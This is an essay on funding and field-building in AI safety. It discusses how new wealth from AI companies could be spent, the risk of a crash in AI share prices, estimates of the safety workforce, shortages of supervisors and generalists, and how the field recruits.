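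In *The Flood*, Anton Leicht worries more about a lack of variety among policy groups than about donors protecting a company. He argues that only a handful of policy groups in Washington are ready to take large donations, and that most of them follow the same political strategy. When two members of Congress drafted a bill that would have strengthened federal oversight of advanced AI but overridden many state laws, prominent safety groups attacked it, and one ran advertisements against a sponsor. Leicht liked the draft and admits that this biases him, but his point that a donor who disagreed with these groups' strategy would have few others to fund doesn't depend on the bill's merits.

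### Whether to spend before the money arrives

Leicht wants funders to build a wider range of organisations before the new donors look for somewhere to give. Jeff Kaufman made a related point about his own donations, arguing that if much more money is coming next year, a dollar given now does more good than one given then, because the best opportunities will soon have plenty of funders.

The shortage of grantmakers strengthens the case for preparing early. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Julian Hazell (2026) estimates that there are perhaps 30 to 60 of them worldwide. The funders in Manifund's bulletin expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, which is roughly $31 million per grantmaker if there are 60. Another $1.1 billion a year from Anthropic's founders would raise that to nearly $50 million. Grantmakers could handle these sums by making larger grants to organisations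 they already know, but this would leave newcomers and small projects worse off.

For example, a funder might make an early grant of $500,000 to a new organisation that has a 20% chance of succeeding. If it succeeds, donors in 2028 can give it $10 million, which will do 1.5 times as much good as it would in the next-best place. Success would therefore add the equivalent of $5 million, so the expected gain is $1 million, twice the cost of the grant. If there is only a 50% chance that the later donors turn up, the expected gain falls to $500,000 and the funder breaks even.

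A funder can agree that organisations take time to build and still refuse to pay for one now if they doubt that later funding will come. Founders and their staff also bear some of the risk. After 2022, people who had relied on FTX's promises to expand had to cut back or quickly find another donor.

There may also be too few good projects to fund. Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that his team had been short of grantmakers. But when the team looked for opportunities it was missing, it was somewhat surprised to find few excellent ones ready to go. Coefficient Giving has chosen to help create such projects rather than wait for them, most visibly through Project Tailwind. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, has said the organisation might grow a lot because it wants to spend faster in response to the expected money, but he doesn't expect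 it to play an overwhelmingly dominant role.

The safest early spending would be worthwhile even if the AI windfall never came. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to people in extreme poverty, has spent 2026 building a supply chain for the cheap mobile phones that recipients need to get their payments. It can use the phones whether or not the windfall arrives. In AI safety, training another ten grantmakers would be similarly useful, because funders say they are already short of them. Starting a training programme that needs $10 million a year from donors who haven't committed anything would be riskier.

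### If AI shares crash

Anthropic's staff would add hundreds of independent donors, so the field would suffer less if one donor lost interest, as Good Ventures did in 2024. They wouldn't help nearly as much in a market crash, because most of their wealth is in Anthropic.

A programme might have five donors, each with a 10% chance of stopping in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance of losing all five in the same year is 1 in 100,000. If they stop only when AI shares collapse, and then all stop together, the chance is 10%, the same as with a single donor.

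Alina Maria Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, writes that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations. Stan also reports Berger's forecast that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. Anthropic has now gone public, but OpenAI hasn't.

In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, written in October and published a week after Anthropic's listing, Austin Chen (2026) asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter reported that Claude's estimate was 10%, and the commenter's own guess would have been higher. Chen suspected that Moskovitz and Tallinn were also heavily exposed to AI. These are informal guesses, but Anthropic's shares did lose more than a quarter of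 their value in four trading days, falling from $111.50 at opening to below the $83 offer price by the following Tuesday, according to Dagens PS. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196* that share prices in general also fell sharply around then.

Shares in large companies often fall sharply in the first year after listing, even without a crash in their industry. In a study of 32 of the biggest listings, more than half fell by at least 50% at some point in that year, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026). Most of Anthropic's staff will first be free to sell their shares during the company's first year of trading.

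Anthropic differs from FTX in ways that matter to grantees. It had revenue of almost $17 billion in its latest quarter, and Kaufman points out that nobody would reclaim donations of legitimately earned shares if the company later failed. But it has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing, so it needs to keep growing fast. If its shares fell 80% from their offer price, the founders' pledge would still be worth about $22 billion, slightly more than Moskovitz's fortune and Good Ventures' assets combined in late 2025. Such a fall would hurt grantees most if they had already hired people expecting the pledge to be worth $112 billion.

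One of Chen's commenters suggested that a crash might not matter much, because funding could be worth far less after one. This makes sense if shares fall because AI progress has stalled, which would give safety researchers more time. It makes much less sense if progress continues but profits disappear, or if, as in Chen's example, the government shuts Anthropic down in favour of a competitor. Safety work would then be as urgent as before, with much less money to pay for it.

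Donors can prepare for a fall in AI share prices by selling some shares early and holding the proceeds in cash or government bonds. They would miss out on gains if AI shares kept rising, but the field would then have plenty of money from other donors. About $12 million held this way would pay for 200 career grants of BlueDot's average size when few other funders could afford them.

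## Whether the programmes produced the workforce the field needs

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, by Stephen McAleese, estimates that the equivalent of about 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety in September 2025, roughly 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. Three years earlier, McAleese had counted about 300 in technical research and 100 in non-technical work.

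McAleese found organisations with web searches and an AI research tool, then visited their websites and estimated how many of their staff worked on safety. He listed 70 technical organisations and 45 non-technical ones. He calculated that the number of technical staff had grown by 21% a year and the number of technical organisations by 24%, while growth in the non-technical field was roughly linear.

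His totals are more useful than his growth rates. He gives only one staff figure per organisation, and seems to have drawn his curve as if each had been its present size since it began. Anthropic's 40 safety researchers, for example, would all count from 2021. That would make the early field look too big and its growth too slow. Comparing the 2022 and 2025 counts gives growth of 26% a year for technical staff and 71% for everyone else, but the second figure is probably much too high. Organisations that already existed in 2022 account for nearly 300 of the non-technical workers on the 2025 list, so either those organisations tripled in size or the first count missed many of their workers.

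The lists also overcount in some places and undercount in others. Apart Research appears twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40. Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence is listed with 25 staff, though someone who works there thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. An academic pointed out that many university researchers work on safety without belonging to a safety organisation, and thought such omissions outweighed the overcounting. The lists also omit BlueDot, Kairos and 80,000 Hours.

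The programmes' own figures are hard to reconcile with these totals. Gertler counts nearly 1,000 people reached by BlueDot who now work full time in AI safety, which is about nine-tenths of McAleese's total for the whole field. BlueDot's figure probably includes people at universities, companies and government departments that McAleese didn't list.

Nobody seems to have updated the count for 2026. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published work on hiring, lists a reliable headcount among the missing data. Kairos and Constellation, which both run training programmes, gave rough figures in April 2026 in *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists*, but didn't explain where they came from.

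| Date | Technical research | Other work | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 300 | 100 | McAleese |
| September 2025 | 600 | 500 | McAleese |
| April 2026 | A few thousand, including policy researchers | A few hundred | Kairos and Constellation |

The increase in the last row probably comes more from a broader definition than from seven months of growth. McAleese also divides the field differently, counting policy research as non-technical.

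### What else made the field grow

In 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, Gertler attributes some of the growth to the surge of interest in AI that followed advanced language models. He doubts the field would have grown nearly as much without active recruitment, and cites Coefficient Giving's 2023 career survey. But the survey can't show how many jobs would have existed without the programmes.

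Governments created many of those jobs. McAleese counts 75 people at the UK's AI Security Institute, 10 at its American counterpart and 50 at the European AI Office. None of these bodies existed in 2022, and their 135 staff make up almost a fifth of the increase between his two counts. He counts another 110 people at Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Training programmes may have helped fill these posts, and advocates may have helped persuade governments to create them. But once a government had decided to open an institute, it would have hired staff even without the training programmes.

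If an employer has money for ten researchers and 40 suitable applicants, another training programme may slightly improve the quality of its hires, but the employer will still hire ten. If the employer can find only six suitable applicants, the programme could add four people to the field. The credit field-building deserves for the growth therefore depends partly on whether employers lacked suitable applicants or funded posts.

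The AI industry has also grown, probably faster. A commenter on the LessWrong version of McAleese's post noted that OpenAI went from about 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000, and that the number of machine learning papers had roughly doubled every two years. The commenter guessed that the number of people making AI more capable was growing by 30–40% a year. If that number grew by 35% a year and the number of safety researchers by 21%, the ratio of safety researchers to capabilities researchers would fall by about two-fifths in five years, even though the safety field would more than double.

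### Many applicants, few supervisors

In late 2025 John Teichman of MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They told him that technical organisations lack senior people who can supervise juniors, so they mostly hire researchers who can work alone from the start. This is the best recent evidence from employers, though Teichman describes it as a synthesis of impressions. He did fewer interviews about governance, and MATS has an interest in how employers see its graduates.

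Suppose a lab has four senior researchers who can each supervise three juniors. Once it has hired 12 juniors, it can't supervise a thirteenth, however able. Another senior researcher would let it hire three more. The lab could receive 50 good applications for a junior post and still be short of researchers.

Kairos and Constellation expected research fellowships to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, far more than the number of posts the field would add if it grew by 21%. That growth would add about 130 posts to the 600 technical workers McAleese counted. The field may be much bigger than that, but even with 3,000 researchers it would add only 630. These figures overstate the mismatch, because the fellowships include part-time programmes such as SPAR, some people take several of them, and others are still students. Workers who leave also create vacancies.

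Advertised jobs also favour experienced candidates. *AIS Hiring Snapshot*, a web page that tracks eight organisations, classes 6% of their openings as accessible to people early in their careers, while 46% have explicitly senior titles. The sample is small, and many jobs are never advertised publicly.

### The shortage outside research

A research vacancy typically attracts dozens of qualified applicants, according to Kairos and Constellation. A vacancy for a programme manager, chief of staff or similar generalist may attract hundreds of applicants, of whom zero to five meet the core requirements. One round of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's policy fellowship drew thousands of applications, but only a few qualified people applied for a job helping to run the fellowship, according to 80,000 Hours.

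Only about 300 people were due to go through non-research fellowships in 2026, and that total includes journalists and people going into government, so it overstates the supply of generalists. Kairos and Constellation estimated that existing field-building programmes led to five to ten generalist hires a year.

They based these claims on their own hiring, conversations with about 30 senior people and anecdotes from unnamed employers. They were also announcing a programme to fix the shortage, the Generator Residency, which brought a first cohort of 27 generalists to Berkeley in summer 2026. But the claims fit other evidence. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that senior operations staff are especially hard to find, and that leaders surveyed in 2024 ranked leadership and strategy as the most valuable skills to recruit for across effective altruism.

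A young would-be recruit made a related argument in 2025, after six months of unsuccessful applications to fellowships. The recruit argued that most training programmes select for research ability, so someone better than 94% of applicants at research might be rejected by all of them, even if they would be better than 99% at advocacy. Those who get in stay in the field, make contacts and prove their commitment. This later helps them get jobs in management and policy, though they were selected for research and may be better suited to it.

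Several experienced readers disagreed with part of this. One, who had done a lot of hiring, would choose a former researcher over a career manager with an MBA to lead a technical team, because the researcher could learn to manage but the manager probably couldn't learn enough to set priorities. A former civil servant agreed, and said that all the non-technical people they had tried to teach technical skills at an effective altruism organisation had dropped out. These replies are convincing for managers of research teams, but they don't justify making someone who handles contracts or organises a fellowship prove themselves as a researcher first.

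Kairos and Constellation divide operations jobs into two kinds. Employers can hire experienced outsiders for "hard ops", such as finance and law, but for "soft ops", such as running a programme, they want people who already know the field. Most of the shortage the two organisations describe is in soft ops, so part of it depends on how much prior knowledge of the field employers insist on.

Within research, computer security is a partial exception to the crowding. In one analysis, nearly half the AI-company jobs on 80,000 Hours' job board required security skills, but few programmes teach them. Governance is harder to assess. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found 15 to 20 fellowships that prepare people for governance work, but almost no recent public information about what employers want. At least a few of those fellowships had taken fewer people than they had room for, which may mean that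 too few applicants met their standards.

### Whether founders are the scarcest of all

An Apollo Research founder argued in *There should be more AI safety orgs* that existing organisations weren't growing fast enough to use all the available talent. EA Funds now makes the same argument for its Transformative AI Fund, and adds that reliable early funding should persuade more people to become founders, since for most people starting an organisation means giving up a safe job for months of uncertain fundraising. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* is also based on the idea that the field needs new institutions and founders to start them.

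In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Ryan Kidd of MATS blames incentives, arguing that researchers get more status, better pay and easier access to shared offices and advisers than people who build organisations. He also thinks that people who worry about AI are rarely willing to start a company, because they tend to be cautious while founders tend to have an appetite for risk. He acknowledges that he is a founder himself and that he has less evidence than he would like.

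*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found no solid evidence on whether the field lacks founders. Everything published on the question relied on anecdotes or general reasoning, and no incubator seemed to have reported a lack of promising founders. The paper guessed that people start AI safety organisations in the low tens each year and that only a few of these achieve much. That could be because there are too few founders, or because there are enough founders but too little support for them.

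One critic of Kidd's post, who had selected grants for the Long-Term Future Fund, also wanted more organisations but thought that encouraging founders in general would backfire. The critic argued that markets don't reward safety, so founders need to understand the problem well to avoid drifting towards whatever customers will buy. The critic gave the example of a young person who sets out to start a safety organisation and ends up selling training exercises for AI models to the big developers. Kidd agreed that founders should develop their ideas carefully, but didn't think they had to publish research first.

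Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, while fellowships turn away thousands of people who want to work in the field. Both can be true if the field lacks people experienced enough to lead a project and supervise others. Founders, research managers and heads of operations all need that experience, and a 12-week research fellowship rarely provides it. Coefficient Giving could test whether founders in particular are scarce by publishing how many Tailwind applicants lacked only a capable leader and how many lacked only a good idea.

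The same critic claimed that half of those finishing MATS, Kidd's own programme, couldn't really explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. Kidd was sure this was wrong. He said that coding test scores, mentors' ratings and job placements had all improved, and that the acceptance rate had dropped from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025. The critic replied that the acceptance rate would also be low if MATS were attracting people who mainly want a prestigious job, and that ratings might have risen because more mentors now look only for machine learning skill.

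Neither had enough evidence to settle the matter. MATS could gather some by asking each cohort to write a short explanation of how AI might cause a catastrophe, and having outsiders mark the answers without knowing which year they came from. But Kidd and the critic also want different things. Kidd was pleased that fellows now spend more time on experiments and less on reading about strategy, and said they had shown little interest in the strategy workshops MATS had tried. Someone who thinks the field mainly needs people to run experiments will see the change that worries the critic as an improvement.

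### Trained people who join AI companies

MATS has about eight alumni working in safety for every one in capabilities. This ratio resolves the worry that the programmes help to speed up AI, but only if safety staff at AI companies do more good than harm, which some critics dispute.

Suppose that, of 100 alumni, 80 work in safety, 10 in capabilities and 10 elsewhere, and that 30 of the 80 are on safety teams at AI companies. Counting those 30 as helpful gives 80 helpful alumni and 10 harmful ones, but someone who thinks they help the companies more than they help safety would count 50 and 40. The 30 is invented, because MATS's alumni survey doesn't give a usable figure for the share at leading AI companies.

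The critic of *AI safety undervalues founders* takes roughly the second view. They argued that people on these teams have pressed others to understate the danger, and that Kimi K2, a Chinese model, was about as likely as Anthropic's models to be safe if scaled up to superhuman ability. Kidd replied that Anthropic's safety work had some value. He said he would like more people doing safety work there and at Kimi's developer, and more non-profits auditing AI companies. He didn't think it was good that AI companies had doubled or tripled in size each year, but he thought it was also bad for safety research to fall behind.

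The kind of work people do at a company also matters. Employers interviewed by MATS Research described two kinds of safety job at the leading AI companies. Researchers test new ideas, and engineers build the successful ones into products without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. The engineering jobs are more open to the objection, since a model that behaves better is also easier to sell. Companies fill those jobs mostly from their existing staff, so recent fellows are more likely to get research jobs. But people change teams, and a survey a year or two after a fellowship would miss anyone who moved to capabilities work later.

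Kidd also said he knew of two start-ups, Mechanize and Calaveras, that have roots in AI safety and now sell training material for AI models, compared with about 150 organisations that promote safety. He thought there were probably other harmful ones he hadn't heard of. The critic expected many more within a year or two, since the business had only recently become very profitable, and offered to bet on it. The number of organisations is also a poor measure of their influence, because one firm that supplied every major developer could do more to speed up AI than dozens of small non-profits could do to make it safer.

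Coefficient Giving seems to share at least the worry about where talented people are most useful. It thinks many people, especially current staff of leading AI companies, could have more impact by starting their own projects. It is the biggest funder of programmes whose graduates often join these companies, and it is now also paying to draw people out of them.

### Recruiting from a small circle

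Employers who can't spare time for training rely heavily on trust. MATS Research found that the strongest evidence in a candidate's favour is having worked with the employer directly or having a recommendation from a colleague the employer knows. Tomasz, the invented physics student, has such a recommendation if he has spent three months with a well-known mentor, but someone who has run projects at a large charity for 15 years may not know anyone who could give one. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports interviews with 13 people who had an average of 15 years' experience in fields such as law, policy and consulting. They called entering AI safety the most complicated career change they had made.

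Some recruiters deliberately look within the effective altruism and AI safety communities. One commenter, whose group had struggled to hire from outside the field, suggested looking for people who had taken on organising roles in effective altruism, such as running study groups. Another agreed, and said their outreach had so far concentrated "very intensely" on people who organise effective altruism and AI safety groups. An anonymous grantmaker told the reviewer behind *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* that funders often have to choose between an inexperienced person who shares their values and an experienced outsider who may not, and thought the first was usually the better choice. The reviewer points out that the grantmaker had also started young, so the argument favoured people with the same background.

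Organisations have practical reasons to hire this way. Someone who doesn't share the goal might lead a small organisation in a different direction, and a newcomer needs months to learn who does what. But recruiters may also underestimate outsiders. The reviewer wrote that, apart from effective altruism, almost no pools of experienced field-builders exist outside AI safety. A reader replied that environmental, labour and religious movements have been doing this work for generations, and that the Sierra Club alone has about four million members and chapters in every American state. The reviewer accepted that the people exist, but said there was no obvious place to find them.

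The reader has the stronger case. Kairos and Constellation are willing to teach management to students who already know about AI risk. An experienced organiser would instead need to learn about AI risk, which introductory courses such as BlueDot's already teach. Nobody has compared how long it takes to teach management to the students with how long it takes to teach AI risk to the organisers.

Employers could also widen their search without lowering their standards. Some of those MATS interviewed suggested four-week work trials, which would let employers assess four or five times as many people as a fellowship does but would produce less research. A group that runs AI safety courses found many of its best people by watching which volunteers got things done, and later started holding volunteer days to find more this way. Both methods give people without contacts a chance to earn a recommendation,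 but they don't help much with location. Another reader of the review observed that most fellowships and jobs are in the United States and Britain, and that the few open to applicants from everywhere are mostly technical.

It is less clear whether narrow recruitment has also narrowed the field's views. Kidd, Habryka and Bergal have all held influential positions in the field, and they disagree about whether safety teams at AI companies help, how fast the field should grow and which research matters. But these are disagreements among people who mostly accept that advanced AI could be catastrophic. Recruiters who require applicants to share that belief will tend to leave out people who would challenge it. A survey could compare the opinions of people who arrived through effective altruism with those of people from universities, government or industry. Bergal says more newcomers now encounter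 AI safety directly, so both groups should be large enough to compare.

One reason to recruit more widely is political. Gertler reports a complaint that the field has made agreement on AI policy harder by associating safety with liberal politics. Kidd notes that Steve Bannon, child-safety campaigners and the advocacy group Encode were among those who helped defeat a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. Some of these allies had no connection with effective altruism, and a field that hires mainly from its own circle will have few people who know how to work with them.

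### Junior researchers and AI tools

The employers in Teichman's interviews expected to need fewer junior people for technical work within two to five years. AI agents can already build whole software features, and senior engineers get more out of them because they notice when the code is badly designed. Junior engineers often accept badly designed code, which someone later has to rewrite.

At the time of the interviews, employers still mostly wanted researchers who could run experiments quickly within an existing line of work. MATS had found much the same in 2024, when it conducted 31 interviews for *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*. But most of the technical organisations Teichman spoke to expected people who start new lines of research to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the experiments. When a reader asked how well the 2024 predictions had held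 up, Teichman said he hadn't formally checked, but his impression was that they had been right about the direction.

Kairos and Constellation think AI may automate safety research sooner than most other kinds of work, so they argue for training generalists, who can move between tasks as the field's needs change. Their argument is plausible for work that depends on relationships and judgment, but much less so for routine administration, which AI may also take over.

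Junior training still has value, because senior researchers start out as juniors. Teichman recommended developing people who need less and less supervision and can eventually mentor others. If that takes five years and AI can do most junior work in three, a fellowship's value will depend more on how many fellows go on to set their own research direction than on the papers they write in the meantime. A funder who expects this would do better to support people with several years of experience, who could start supervising others before AI takes over most junior work. But if automation takes ten years, a funder who stopped training beginners will have made the shortage of supervisors worse.
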